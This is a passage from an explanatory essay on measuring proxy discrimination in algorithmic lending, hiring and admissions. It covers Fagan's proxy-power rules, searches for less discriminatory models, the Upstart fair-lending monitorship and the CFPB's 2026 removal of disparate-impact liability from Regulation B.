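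According to Fagan's summary of her 2024 paper, legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that correlations among inputs are so widespread that it is hard to separate the part of an input's effect that comes from race, and the estimates become unstable. In a standard regression, if the other inputs together account for 90 percent of the variation in race, the margin of error for race's own effect is about three times what it would be if they were unrelated to race. Two samples of borrowers could therefore produce quite different corrections. In the neighborhood example, the corrected weight would be $40 if the analyst estimated the racial difference in repayment at zero, but only $20 if the estimate was $400. The same instability affects the check on whether an input keeps its predictive power, which uses the same regression.

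The method also assumes that the outcomes in the data are fair. Prince and Schwarcz report that Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho, who tested the method on food safety enforcement, warn that it may not suit disparities caused by bias. For example, managers might give low ratings to anyone who has taken a career break because they associate breaks with women. A model trained on those ratings would still penalize career breaks after the analyst controlled for sex, because the managers also marked down men who had taken breaks.

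## Choosing between tools: bans, the lowest score and caps

Fagan's test compares tools that serve a lawful goal equally well. So before anyone calculates a score, the parties have to settle what the goal is, how to measure success, which data to test on, and how large a difference in success they will ignore.

### Goals that can be measured

Fagan contrasts a school goal that can be measured with one that has no agreed measure. If a law school wants 90 percent of an entering class to pass the bar exam, anyone can test an admissions formula against that goal. Harvard told the Supreme Court that it wanted, among other things, to "train future leaders", but a leader could be the head of a large company or perhaps a Boy Scout patrol leader. Until the school decides who counts, nobody can say whether two formulas achieve the goal equally well.

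Many employers never state a goal. Fagan would let the plaintiff propose one, such as profit or lower turnover, along with a tool that serves it. If the judge finds that the goal reasonably describes what the employer wants, the employer would have to state its own goals and their relative importance. An employer could no longer defeat the comparison by saying nothing, but it could still weight its goals to favor the tool it already has.

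### When the record of success is biased

Even when a goal is measurable, the records used to measure it can be misleading. In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, law professor Ignacio Cofone (2025) explains that a model's accuracy is always its accuracy at predicting some recorded outcome, which stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. Employers, for example, cannot directly record who is a good employee, so they use something like managers' ratings or similarity to current staff.

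Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each do the job well. Managers give good ratings to all 50 of those men but to only 30 of the 50 women. Tool H reproduces the ratings, and tool J picks everyone who does the job well:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy against the ratings | Accuracy against real performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool H | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
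| Tool J | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |

An analyst who has only the ratings would reject tool J as less accurate before comparing proxy power. None of Fagan's rules can detect this error, because they all take the measure of success as given. The employer needs a different measure, such as sales or completed work.

Cofone concludes that there is no general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, but accepts that one may arise in particular situations. A lender with sound repayment records could face a tradeoff if repayment differs between groups.

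Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, also point out that a lender's records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If a new tool would approve some of those applicants, the lender cannot use its records to measure the tool's accuracy for them.

### What counts as equally good

Two tools with the same accuracy can cost a lender very different amounts. Refusing a good borrower loses the interest, while approving a bad one can lose the whole loan. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default. Suppose two tools each make 100 errors. The first wrongly refuses 80 people and wrongly approves 20, and the second wrongly refuses 20 and wrongly approves 80. If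 a lost good account costs 1 and a default costs 3, the first tool's errors cost 140 and the second's cost 260. Gillis and colleagues therefore require an alternative to do no worse on either kind of error.

The parties also need to agree on a margin, meaning how much worse an alternative can perform and still pass. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) write in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that computer scientists who study equally good models have in mind differences as small as 97.8989 versus 97.8990 percent. Some lenders allow much more. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and colleagues heard of a few that build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one within 1 or 2 percent of the target performance. Fagan expects that courts may develop a standard of "practical equivalence" but does not say how large the margin should be. The Office of Legal Counsel's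 2026 reading of Title VII would allow almost no margin. The parties should fix the margin before they see any results, because an alternative that is 1 point less accurate passes with a 2-point margin but fails with a half-point one.

### Fresh test data

Neither side should test a tool on data it used to build the tool. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's development records and every applicant in its later records. It is perfectly accurate on the first set of records and has no outcome gap on the second, yet no lender could use it. Flexible models can produce a similar result by memorizing their training data.

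Developers normally guard against this by holding some records back. But in a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have seen all the records before proposing an alternative. Laufer and colleagues would therefore have the court ask whether it can reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. A court should be more skeptical of a complex model that beats a simple one on old data, since complex models are more likely to have memorized that data.

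They also say that a court deciding whether a firm did something wrong should use the data the firm had when it built the tool, but that later data also helps in deciding what the firm should use from now on. Fagan's solution is a "lock-box" of test data that neither side can see until both have built their tools. This works well with real data, but Fagan also allows synthetic data, in which case the quality of the test depends on how closely that data resembles real data.

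### Banning near-perfect proxies

Fagan's first rule prohibits inputs that are perfect or almost perfect substitutes for a protected characteristic. The argument is that if a college can predict academic success from grades and test scores, it has no good reason to add an input that only sorts applicants by race. The rule is also easy to apply, because nobody has to build an alternative tool.

Fagan wants to keep the ban narrow because most useful inputs are partial proxies, but even a narrow ban could have wide effects. In one example, 100 of a college's 40,000 applicants attended racially segregated high schools, so high school reveals race for only 0.25 percent of the pool. Fagan thinks a college that knew this would probably have to stop considering high school for everyone, because places are limited and any effect on those 100 applicants affects the rest. It probably couldn't use a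 separate formula for the 100 either, because that would amount to sorting them by race.

Fagan also cites a government report that 14 percent of American schoolchildren attend schools where almost all the students are of one race or ethnicity. Fagan expects the rule to apply only rarely, but on this reasoning nearly every large college would have to ignore which high school applicants attended. A better version of the rule would depend on how many decisions the near-perfect proxy changes.

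### Requiring the lowest score

The second rule, Fagan's main proposal, is to choose the tool with the least total proxy power from among equally successful tools. This rule needs no threshold, and it becomes stricter as new data and methods make better tools possible.

The rule is hardest to apply when two tools are almost equally successful. Suppose an input raises annual profit by $100 per employee but causes a severe imbalance between men and women. Strictly, a tool without that input is not equally good, so the employer can keep using the input. Fagan is uneasy about this result, but also about forbidding the input, because the employer would then have to aim for slightly less than maximum profit. Fagan wants other parts of the law to decide which goals are lawful. Calling the two tools practically equivalent doesn't really avoid the problem. For a company with 10,000 employees, the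 difference is $1 million a year, and someone still has to decide whether that is too little to matter.

Under this rule, a decision-maker also never knows when to stop looking for a better tool, because one might always exist. Proxies that work in opposite directions can cancel out, so the tool with the lowest score may have a larger outcome gap than another tool.

### Capping the score

Fagan's third rule caps proxy power, for example at 5 percent. Once a tool is under the cap, its owner can stop searching, and courts can ignore any differences between tools that are both under it, so nobody has to make detailed comparisons. The cap would also block a tool that became slightly more successful by relying much more on proxies. Fagan thinks caps suit stable fields, such as lending and admissions, where experience can show what is achievable. The cap might later fall to 3 percent or rise above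 6 percent.

Fagan first describes the 5 percent as a margin of error for the difference between two tools, but then uses it in an example as a limit on each tool. In the example, adding race raises R-squared by 4 points for a tool with five proxies and by 6 points for a tool with ten. Only the first tool is within the limit, so the college must prefer it. If 5 points were a margin of error, the two tools would tie, because they differ by only 2 points.

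The more serious problem is that Fagan states the cap in cumulative R-squared, which tends to rank tools in the wrong order. Of the previous section's three lending tools, E and F would pass a 5-point cap, because adding race raises their R-squared by 5 points and 1 point respectively. Tool G would fail with a rise of 8 points, even though its inputs are unrelated to race. Race alone accounts for 8 percent of the variation in repayment in that example, so tool G's owner could comply by switching to proxies for race that capture at least 3 of those 8 points. If race alone accounted for only 4 percent, the cap would usually have no effect, because even a tool made entirely of proxies would pass.

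A cap would make more sense for a score that rises with proxy use, such as Yeom and colleagues' measures of association and influence. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and Fagan's 5 percent is only an illustration.

### How chance can reverse a ranking

Every score comes from a sample of people, so the better tool can look worse by chance. Suppose the true outcome gap is 10 points for tool K and 8 points for tool L. An analyst tests both on the same 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, and the tools give different results for 10 percent of them. The measured difference between the two gaps will have a standard error of about 2 points, so roughly one test in six will rank the tools in the wrong order. With 10,000 applicants, fewer than one test in 1,000 will rank them wrongly.

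The analyst should therefore report the difference between the tools with a margin of error, not just two separate scores. In this example, a typical result for 1,000 applicants would be "2 points, plus or minus 4", which shows that either tool could have the lower true score.

For a complicated score such as total proxy power, the analyst can use the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from the same applicants, with repeats allowed, recalculates both scores, and does this thousands of times. The results show how much the difference between the scores varies and how often the ranking changes. The analyst should also try other reasonable formulas, because the bootstrap does not show whether a different formula would change the ranking.

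Choosing the lowest score out of many makes the problem worse, because that score is usually partly due to chance and will tend to rise on new data. An analyst who searches through many models needs three sets of records: one to build the models, one to choose among them, and one to measure the chosen model's score.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a formal test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair as the tool in question, and better in at least one of these respects. The test assumes that no such alternative exists and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. This favors the defendant when there is little data, and failing to find a contradiction does not prove that no alternative exists.

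### Conflicts between protected groups

A change that helps one protected group may harm another. In Fagan's example, adding military history to a hiring model produces equal numbers of men and women but fewer offers to Native Americans. Fagan suggests choosing the tool with the lowest average proxy power across the protected characteristics.

A tool can have a low average proxy power but a high proxy power for one protected characteristic. Suppose tool M has a proxy power of 0.02 for sex and 0.10 for race, and tool N has 0.07 for both. Tool M has the lower average (0.06 against 0.07), but tool N has the lower maximum. Users of Gillis and colleagues' search method can choose to minimize either the average gap or the largest one.

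Fagan also considers accounting for how many people from each group are likely to apply. If no Native Americans apply, using military history does them no harm. But this approach gives the least protection to the smallest groups, and a group may have few applicants because the employer has turned its members away before.

Conflicts can also arise within one group. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) warn that narrowing the gap in lending outcomes could make decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers less accurate. They used a simulated lender to show how a regulator could give weight to both equal outcomes and equal accuracy.

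### Formulas invented after the fact

Fagan points out that a dishonest university could choose its students in secret and then look for a harmless formula that would have chosen the same people. The formula might use the first letter of each applicant's surname, or volunteer work at a food bank combined with the grade in one particular class. If the formula's proxy power is low, plaintiffs will struggle to find a better one, even if the real process was discriminatory.

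With enough inputs, such a formula is easy to find. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of half the applicants, give more than a million possible combinations. Among 1,000 applicants, almost everyone would have a unique combination, so a complicated enough formula could reproduce any list of admitted students. That formula would probably predict academic success badly, which Fagan sees as one constraint on the university.

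Fagan suggests two remedies. The first is to prefer the tool with fewer inputs when two tools have the same success and the same proxy power. This would rarely help, because an invented formula would be designed to have lower proxy power than the plaintiff's tool, so the two would not be tied. The second, a cap on the number of inputs, would help more, but it would also rule out legitimate tools that combine many weak predictors.

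The other remedy is for the university to announce its formula before the admissions season or commit to it for several years. This is much stronger, because anyone with the applicants' data can run the formula and check whether it produces the actual decisions. Applicants might tailor their applications to a published formula, but the university could avoid this by depositing a sealed copy with a third party instead.

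### Comparing outcome gaps directly

The main rival to Fagan's rules is to compare whole models instead of scoring their inputs. The analyst builds many models, keeps those that work as well as the current one, and chooses the one with the smallest outcome gap. This is the usual way to look for a less discriminatory alternative, and it measures what a plaintiff has to prove at the third step of a disparate-impact case. It also works on tools whose inputs nobody can interpret, and opposing proxies don't distort it. Nobody can defeat it with an invented formula, because the comparison uses the real decisions.

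Fagan partly concedes the point. In one example, a committee meets in private to consider 300 managers for promotion and rejects all 25 who are over 40. Nobody can measure the committee's proxy power. Fagan would still let the plaintiffs win if they produced an algorithm with the same projected profit and a better balance of ages, and says that in such cases "outputs can simply be compared".

The method would miss the bank that closed its racial gap by making extra offers to people who did not want loans, so someone still has to examine how the chosen tool works. It also selects a tool based on its effect on each racial group, which the Office of Legal Counsel would regard as intentional discrimination.

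### Why many equally accurate models exist

The search depends on model multiplicity, which means that many different models can be equally accurate. Black and colleagues illustrate this in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* with an example of ten people. If the best achievable error rate is 10 percent, ten different models could each get a different one of the ten wrong. With two errors, there are 45 possible pairs of people a model could get wrong.

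Where the errors fall can change the outcome gap. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. Both of these models make one wrong approval and one wrong refusal:

| | Wrong approval | Wrong refusal | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | A man | A woman | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points |
| Second model | A man | A man | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

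Developers can produce different models through choices such as which records to train on, which inputs to include and which settings to use. Even an ordinary regression, which has only one solution for a given dataset, changes when the developer divides the data differently. A developer who looks only at accuracy won't necessarily choose the fairest of these models. Black and colleagues conclude that when a tool has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists.

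Counting possible errors does not prove this, because no real model may produce the pattern of errors that someone wants. Laufer and colleagues worked out what is possible in principle. They measure a tool's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves, minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how costly bad loans are. The most useful tool with no outcome gap then scores:

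1 − (smaller of n₁/n₊ and λn₂/n₋) × (difference in repayment rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower repayment rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay. Suppose each group has 100 people, 60 in the first and 40 in the second would repay, and λ is 1. The result is 0.8, which in this case corresponds to 90 percent accuracy. A perfect tool would approve 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second. Refusing 20 good borrowers in the first group closes this gap but adds 20 errors among the 200 people.

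So any tool with 90 percent accuracy or less has, in principle, an equally accurate alternative with no gap. At 95 percent, the accuracy of the models in Fagan's loan example, the gap could fall from 20 points to 10 but could not disappear. These calculations rule out the defense that the gap is mathematically unavoidable, but they require knowing in advance who will repay, so they don't give a lender a model it can use.

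Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest gap is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. However, a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the smallest gap as it wanted. The researchers therefore suggest counting an alternative only if it improves on the original by a meaningful amount.

### What the searches found

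Gillis and colleagues developed a method that searches all linear models for the one with the smallest gap, subject to limits on both kinds of error. It can also prove that no linear model does better, which would help an honest lender defend itself. They tried it on three public datasets: 10,459 records from the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records and 32,561 Adult census records. On each dataset, they audited two types of original model under three sets of conditions, for 18 audits in total. They measured the gap as the difference between groups in how often the model wrongly refused someone. In the FICO data, they compared people with short and long credit files, and file length is not a protected characteristic.

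The search found a less discriminatory model in all 18 audits, and the gap was still smaller on new data in 15 of them. Two of the three failures were in the small German dataset. These are the results when the original model was a logistic regression, under standard conditions:

| Data | Gap on the search data | Gap on new data | Wrong approvals on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
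| German credit | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Adult | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The last column matters as much as the gaps. The German alternative approved 62 percent of the people who should have been refused, so no lender would consider it as good as the original model. In 16 of the 18 audits, the alternative had a higher rate of at least one of the two types of error on new data than the original model, although the increase was sometimes less than a percentage point. The alternatives met the performance limits on the data used for the search, but that was only a fifth of each dataset, or 200 people in the German case. The experiment is good evidence that gaps can shrink, but weaker evidence that they can shrink without raising error rates.

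Laufer and colleagues tried a much simpler search. They retrained the same type of model many times on random samples of the data, or with a different random starting point. They then took 100 of these models, chose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates on one set of records, and measured it on another. They repeated this 2,000 times for each type of model. In the Adult data, the results compared with the average of the 100 models were:

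| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen model really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new starting points | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate type of model here. The search made it slightly fairer and slightly more useful, but its gap was wide to begin with. In the German data, the search produced no statistically significant improvement. The chosen model had the smallest gap on new data less than 2 percent of the time, little better than picking one of the 100 models at random.

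These results matter for lawsuits because a firm that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to have been fairer than the one it chose. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue against punishing firms for considering and rejecting such a model. If courts did so, firms would have a reason not to search.

### Who should search

Under current law, the plaintiff has to find the alternative, and Fagan would keep that rule. A company that has to search its own models has a strong incentive to stop early, and a court would have trouble judging whether it stopped too soon. Fagan instead proposes a competition in which each side builds a tool and runs it on the lock-box data. The winner is the tool that achieves the goal with the least proxy power. Fagan accepts that building a model is expensive for one rejected applicant, but thinks class actions, contingency fees or a philanthropist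 could cover the cost.

Black and colleagues' 2024 article argues instead that the developer should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The developer already has the data and is testing many versions of the model, so it can also check the outcome gap. Applicants usually have none of this, so if they have to find the alternative, their success depends mostly on how much money they have. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, describes alternatives as "a legal backwater" for decades, because plaintiffs could not find them and defendants had little reason to look.

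The proposed duty would require a firm to collect or estimate demographic data, test its model before and after launch, try reasonable changes, adopt a fairer model if it finds one, and record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues would make this duty part of the employer's or lender's defense at step two. They cite four federal appeals court decisions from 1971 to 1974 as support, but acknowledge that no court has ruled on such a duty for algorithms.

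Fagan's objection that "reasonable" is expensive to judge has some merit, but researchers have begun to make the standard more precise. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search as a decision about when to stop. The firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in the gap is large enough to justify another attempt. A court could check a record of that calculation without repeating the search.

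A more basic difficulty with Fagan's own proposal is that plaintiffs rarely have what they need to compete. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that investigators lack efficient methods for finding models that are equally accurate and less biased. It cites a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm in which the complaint raised the question of whether a less discriminatory way of processing claims was available. Fagan recognizes the access problem and makes the whole proposal conditional on plaintiffs getting adequate test data.

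In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, law professors Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026) argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people. Anyone with access to a model can remove an input, retrain the model and measure the difference, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's judgment with one factor removed. Yet applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler think this lack of information is the main obstacle to applying the law to algorithms.

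Kim and Eisler propose letting testers send in fictitious applications and sue over what they find, requiring companies to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators the right to audit those outcomes. None of these reforms would require a company to reveal its code. They would make outcome gaps much easier to detect, but a plaintiff who wanted to build a competing tool would still need individual applicants' inputs and a record of how they turned out. Kim and Eisler also warn that correcting a disparity may require a redesign that takes race into account, which the Supreme Court has been making harder to justify.

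## Using the measure in lending

Proxy power is better suited to lending than to hiring or admissions because lenders record whether each borrower repaid. They also make many similar decisions from a standard set of inputs, so an analyst can run two models on the same past borrowers and compare the results. Fagan treats repayment as a clearly lawful goal.

People can still disagree about the goal. Fagan imagines a lender that avoids paying for credit reports by using its own model, which relies heavily on zip code. The lender could argue that saving money is a legitimate business need. The case for making it switch to a credit-score model is clearer if the two models cost about the same.

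### The digital-footprint study

Fagan's loan example builds on a real study, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), which examined 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a small loan. If a customer ignored three reminders, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, which the researchers counted as a default. For 254,808 of the purchases, the shop also had a credit bureau score. Fagan identifies the shop as Wayfair.de, but Berg and colleagues say only that it is similar to Wayfair.

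The digital footprint consisted of ten inputs. Five described the visit: the device type, the operating system, how the customer reached the site, whether they had blocked tracking, and the time of day. The other five came from what the customer typed: the email provider, whether the email address contained their name, whether it contained a number, whether they mistyped it, and whether they wrote their name or shipping address entirely in lower case.

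| Customers with a credit bureau score | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Tablet | 0.91% |
| Mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Android | 1.79% |
| Email from T-Online, a premium provider | 0.51% |
| Email from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Mistake in the email address | 5.09% |
| Mac computer and T-Online email | 0.36% |
| Android and Yahoo email | 4.30% |
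| Lowest fifth of credit bureau scores | 2.12% |
| Highest fifth of credit bureau scores | 0.39% |

Phone users defaulted about as often as customers in the lowest fifth of credit bureau scores. Berg and colleagues compared whole models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. The AUC was 68.3 percent for the credit bureau score, 69.6 percent for the digital footprint and 73.6 percent for both together. In the journal version, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) say the footprint matches the bureau score.

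The study did not measure proxy power for race, and Fagan made up the scores of 0.05 and 0.08 for illustration. Fagan expects some link between phone type and race because Android phones are cheaper than iPhones, so their owners may earn less on average, and income differs by race. This reasoning is plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate proxy power.

Berg and colleagues checked age and gender by adding both to the model, along with region, date, purchase amount and type of product. The weights on the footprint barely changed, except that the weight on T-Online email fell by nearly a quarter, which makes sense because T-Online's customers tend to be older and richer. An American lender could run the same check with race if it had the data.

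Fagan's test also fits the real results less well than the invented ones. The footprint and the bureau score have little information in common, so the most accurate model uses both. A lender could reject a model that uses only one of them as less accurate, even though the combined model contains every proxy in both. Fagan's rule would then require nothing of the lender until someone found another model that predicted default as well as the combined one.

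Percentage accuracy, the measure in Fagan's example, is a poor guide when defaults are rare. In this data, a model that predicted every customer would pay would be right 99 percent of the time, but it would not identify any of the customers who default. A model with Fagan's 95 percent accuracy would make about five times as many errors as that model.

The German bureau score is an awkward benchmark for American law too. Berg and colleagues note that the bureau is allowed to use gender, age and addresses, which American bureaus are not. Fagan's own credit-score model includes age. Age is a protected characteristic in American lending law, although lenders may use it in a statistically sound scoring system under certain conditions.

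### What a real comparison would need

To calculate proxy power for two actual lending models, an analyst would need:

- **American applications with the inputs for both models.** An email provider that attracts richer customers in Germany may have no equivalent in the United States.
- **The result of each loan.** This should include how much the lender lost, because a missed final payment costs far less than a loan that the borrower never repays.
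- **Evidence about refused applicants.** The German shop's records contain none, because it did not offer deferred payment to anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 10 percent.
- **Each applicant's race.** Mortgage lenders have to ask for it, but Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, generally prohibits asking on other consumer loan applications. For most loans the analyst would have only estimates, with the errors that imputation brings.
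- **Enough defaults in each group.** At the German shop's default rate, 10,000 borrowers would produce 94 defaults, and a group that made up a tenth of the borrowers might account for only nine of them.
- **The cost of running each model.** Without this, the lender can argue that the alternative is not equally good.

A mortgage lender could assemble most of this from its own files. A rejected applicant could not.

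### How lenders screen their inputs

Lenders do not normally calculate a single score like Fagan's. Many instead use the green, yellow and red lists that Black and colleagues described.

Some entries on such a list are easy to settle. A lender may not use race, sex or another protected characteristic in a scoring model, with a limited exception for age. It may ask for credit-related information even if that information reveals marital status. Until 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B also discussed a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. This requirement would exclude more women and minority applicants, but it was probably lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for a loan of that size.

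The doubtful entries are mostly newer kinds of data, such as where an applicant went to school. A U.S. Senate review of lenders' use of educational data notes that federal and state regulators have long worried that judging applicants by the school they attended can discriminate against minority borrowers.

In 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required Upstart, the lending platform where Sharma works, to test its model or its variables for adverse impact. This included testing groups of variables, whose combined effects a one-at-a-time screen would miss. Upstart also had to look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs.

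### The Upstart reports

Upstart's machine-learning model uses information about applicants' education and their credit records. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, objected that using education data could disadvantage communities of color. They and Upstart agreed to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024, which give an unusually detailed public account of fair-lending tests on a commercial AI model.

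The model predicts each applicant's risk of default and chance of repaying early, since both affect the lender's income. Upstart turns these predictions into an interest rate and refuses the applicant if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum.

The monitor tested for outcome gaps and proxies separately. For approvals, it used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approved 45 percent of black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.75. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), treats a gap as serious if the ratio is below 0.90 and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between the groups' average rates by the standard deviation and used a threshold of 0.30.

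The second and third reports give results for three quarters between early 2021 and early 2022, and Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in all three. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but the gap was too small to reach the threshold. The monitor did not adjust for creditworthiness, because a less discriminatory model may exist even if every input is legitimate.

However, the proxy tests in the second report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), found no input that on its own appeared to be a meaningful predictor of race or national origin. The monitor could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, so it could not rule out proxies altogether.

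Some inputs revealed whether a borrower was 62 or older. The monitor concluded that these inputs were probably not acting as proxies, because they did not predict repayment solely or largely through age. This reasoning resembles the check for whether an input keeps its predictive power. Upstart nevertheless adopted a written policy of truncating inputs so that they reveal less about age, and the monitor recommended more truncation for non-traditional data.

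A model can therefore pass a proxy screen and produce a large outcome gap. Suppose a model adds up 100 equally weighted inputs that are unrelated to one another within each group, and white applicants average 0.05 standard deviations higher on each. If the groups are the same size, each input has a correlation of only about 0.025 with race and would pass any ordinary screen. But the differences accumulate, so the groups' average scores are almost half a standard deviation apart, well above the monitor's threshold of 0.30. Fagan's total could detect this pattern because it adds up small effects.

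### School data and the Earnest settlement

Upstart also switched from grouping schools by the average SAT and ACT scores of incoming students to grouping them by graduates' median income. It then adjusted the incomes for schools where at least 80 percent of students belonged to the same minority group, so that the average for these schools equaled the average for the others.

Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at the minority-serving schools and $50,000 at the others. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10 percent above its group's average, so the model would treat it like a school in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. This adjustment removes the average difference between the two groups but keeps the differences within each. It also requires Upstart to classify schools by race, which a court hostile to race-conscious adjustments might reject.

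In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest in a case involving a similar input. The state alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the "cohort default rate" of each applicant's school, the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a few years of starting repayment. The state said this reduced approval rates and worsened loan terms for black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Because the case settled, no court decided whether using the variable was unlawful.

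The cohort default rate describes an applicant's former classmates, so two people with the same income and payment record can get different scores. Under Fagan's test, Earnest would have to drop the variable if a model based on the applicants' own finances predicted repayment equally well. Otherwise, Earnest could keep the variable, even if it correlated strongly with race.

### The dispute over an alternative model

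In its third report, the monitor identified a model that would probably have reduced the approval gap for black applicants while meeting Upstart's business needs. Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended repeating the search on the newer version.

The two sides could not agree on how accurate an alternative had to be. Any model's future performance is uncertain, so the monitor calculated a range within which Upstart's existing model was likely to perform. The monitor was willing to accept an alternative that performed within that range, but acknowledged that a court might instead require it to be statistically equal or better on Upstart's chosen accuracy measure.

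The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) says Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not the proposed alternative model. According to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Upstart argued that the change would make its model less accurate. When Relman Colfax ended its work, it still found no quantitative evidence of close proxies, and it still found an approval gap that a viable alternative would probably have narrowed.

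This disagreement tests Fagan's proposal in practice and shows how much the proposal depends on the margin. Even with a cooperative lender, access to the model and years of work, the parties could not agree on when two models were equally good.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. For decades, the regulation recognized an "effects test" much like the three steps under Title VII. Fagan based the lending version of the comparative test on this effects test.

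On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the test, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The agency concludes in the rule's official text, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

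The new wording takes a narrower view of proxies than the Upstart monitor, which treated any input that functions as a close proxy as a form of direct discrimination. Under the new wording, a machine-learning model could give heavy weight to a near-perfect substitute for race, and the lender would apparently not be liable unless someone had intended that result or applied the input for that purpose.

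The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws, but those laws refer to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, bans practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

Opponents reply that the Supreme Court also allowed such claims under section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that section 805 has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit act has no similar exemption. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which says that *Griggs* should guide how courts apply the credit act. The CFPB gives that report little weight because Congress did not put the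 *Griggs* test in the statute.

Courts have not settled whether the act allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed, without deciding, that the act allows them. The CFPB acknowledges that courts have the final say, so private plaintiffs can still argue that the new rule misreads the law.

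Several lenders asked for confirmation that they could still use "proxy analysis" to check their own lending. They meant estimating applicants' race from other data, such as surnames and addresses, rather than looking for proxies inside a model. The CFPB declined to address this, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left it to the courts to decide whether statistics alone can establish intentional discrimination.

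### Lawsuits and state enforcement

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging a rule that ends disparate-impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

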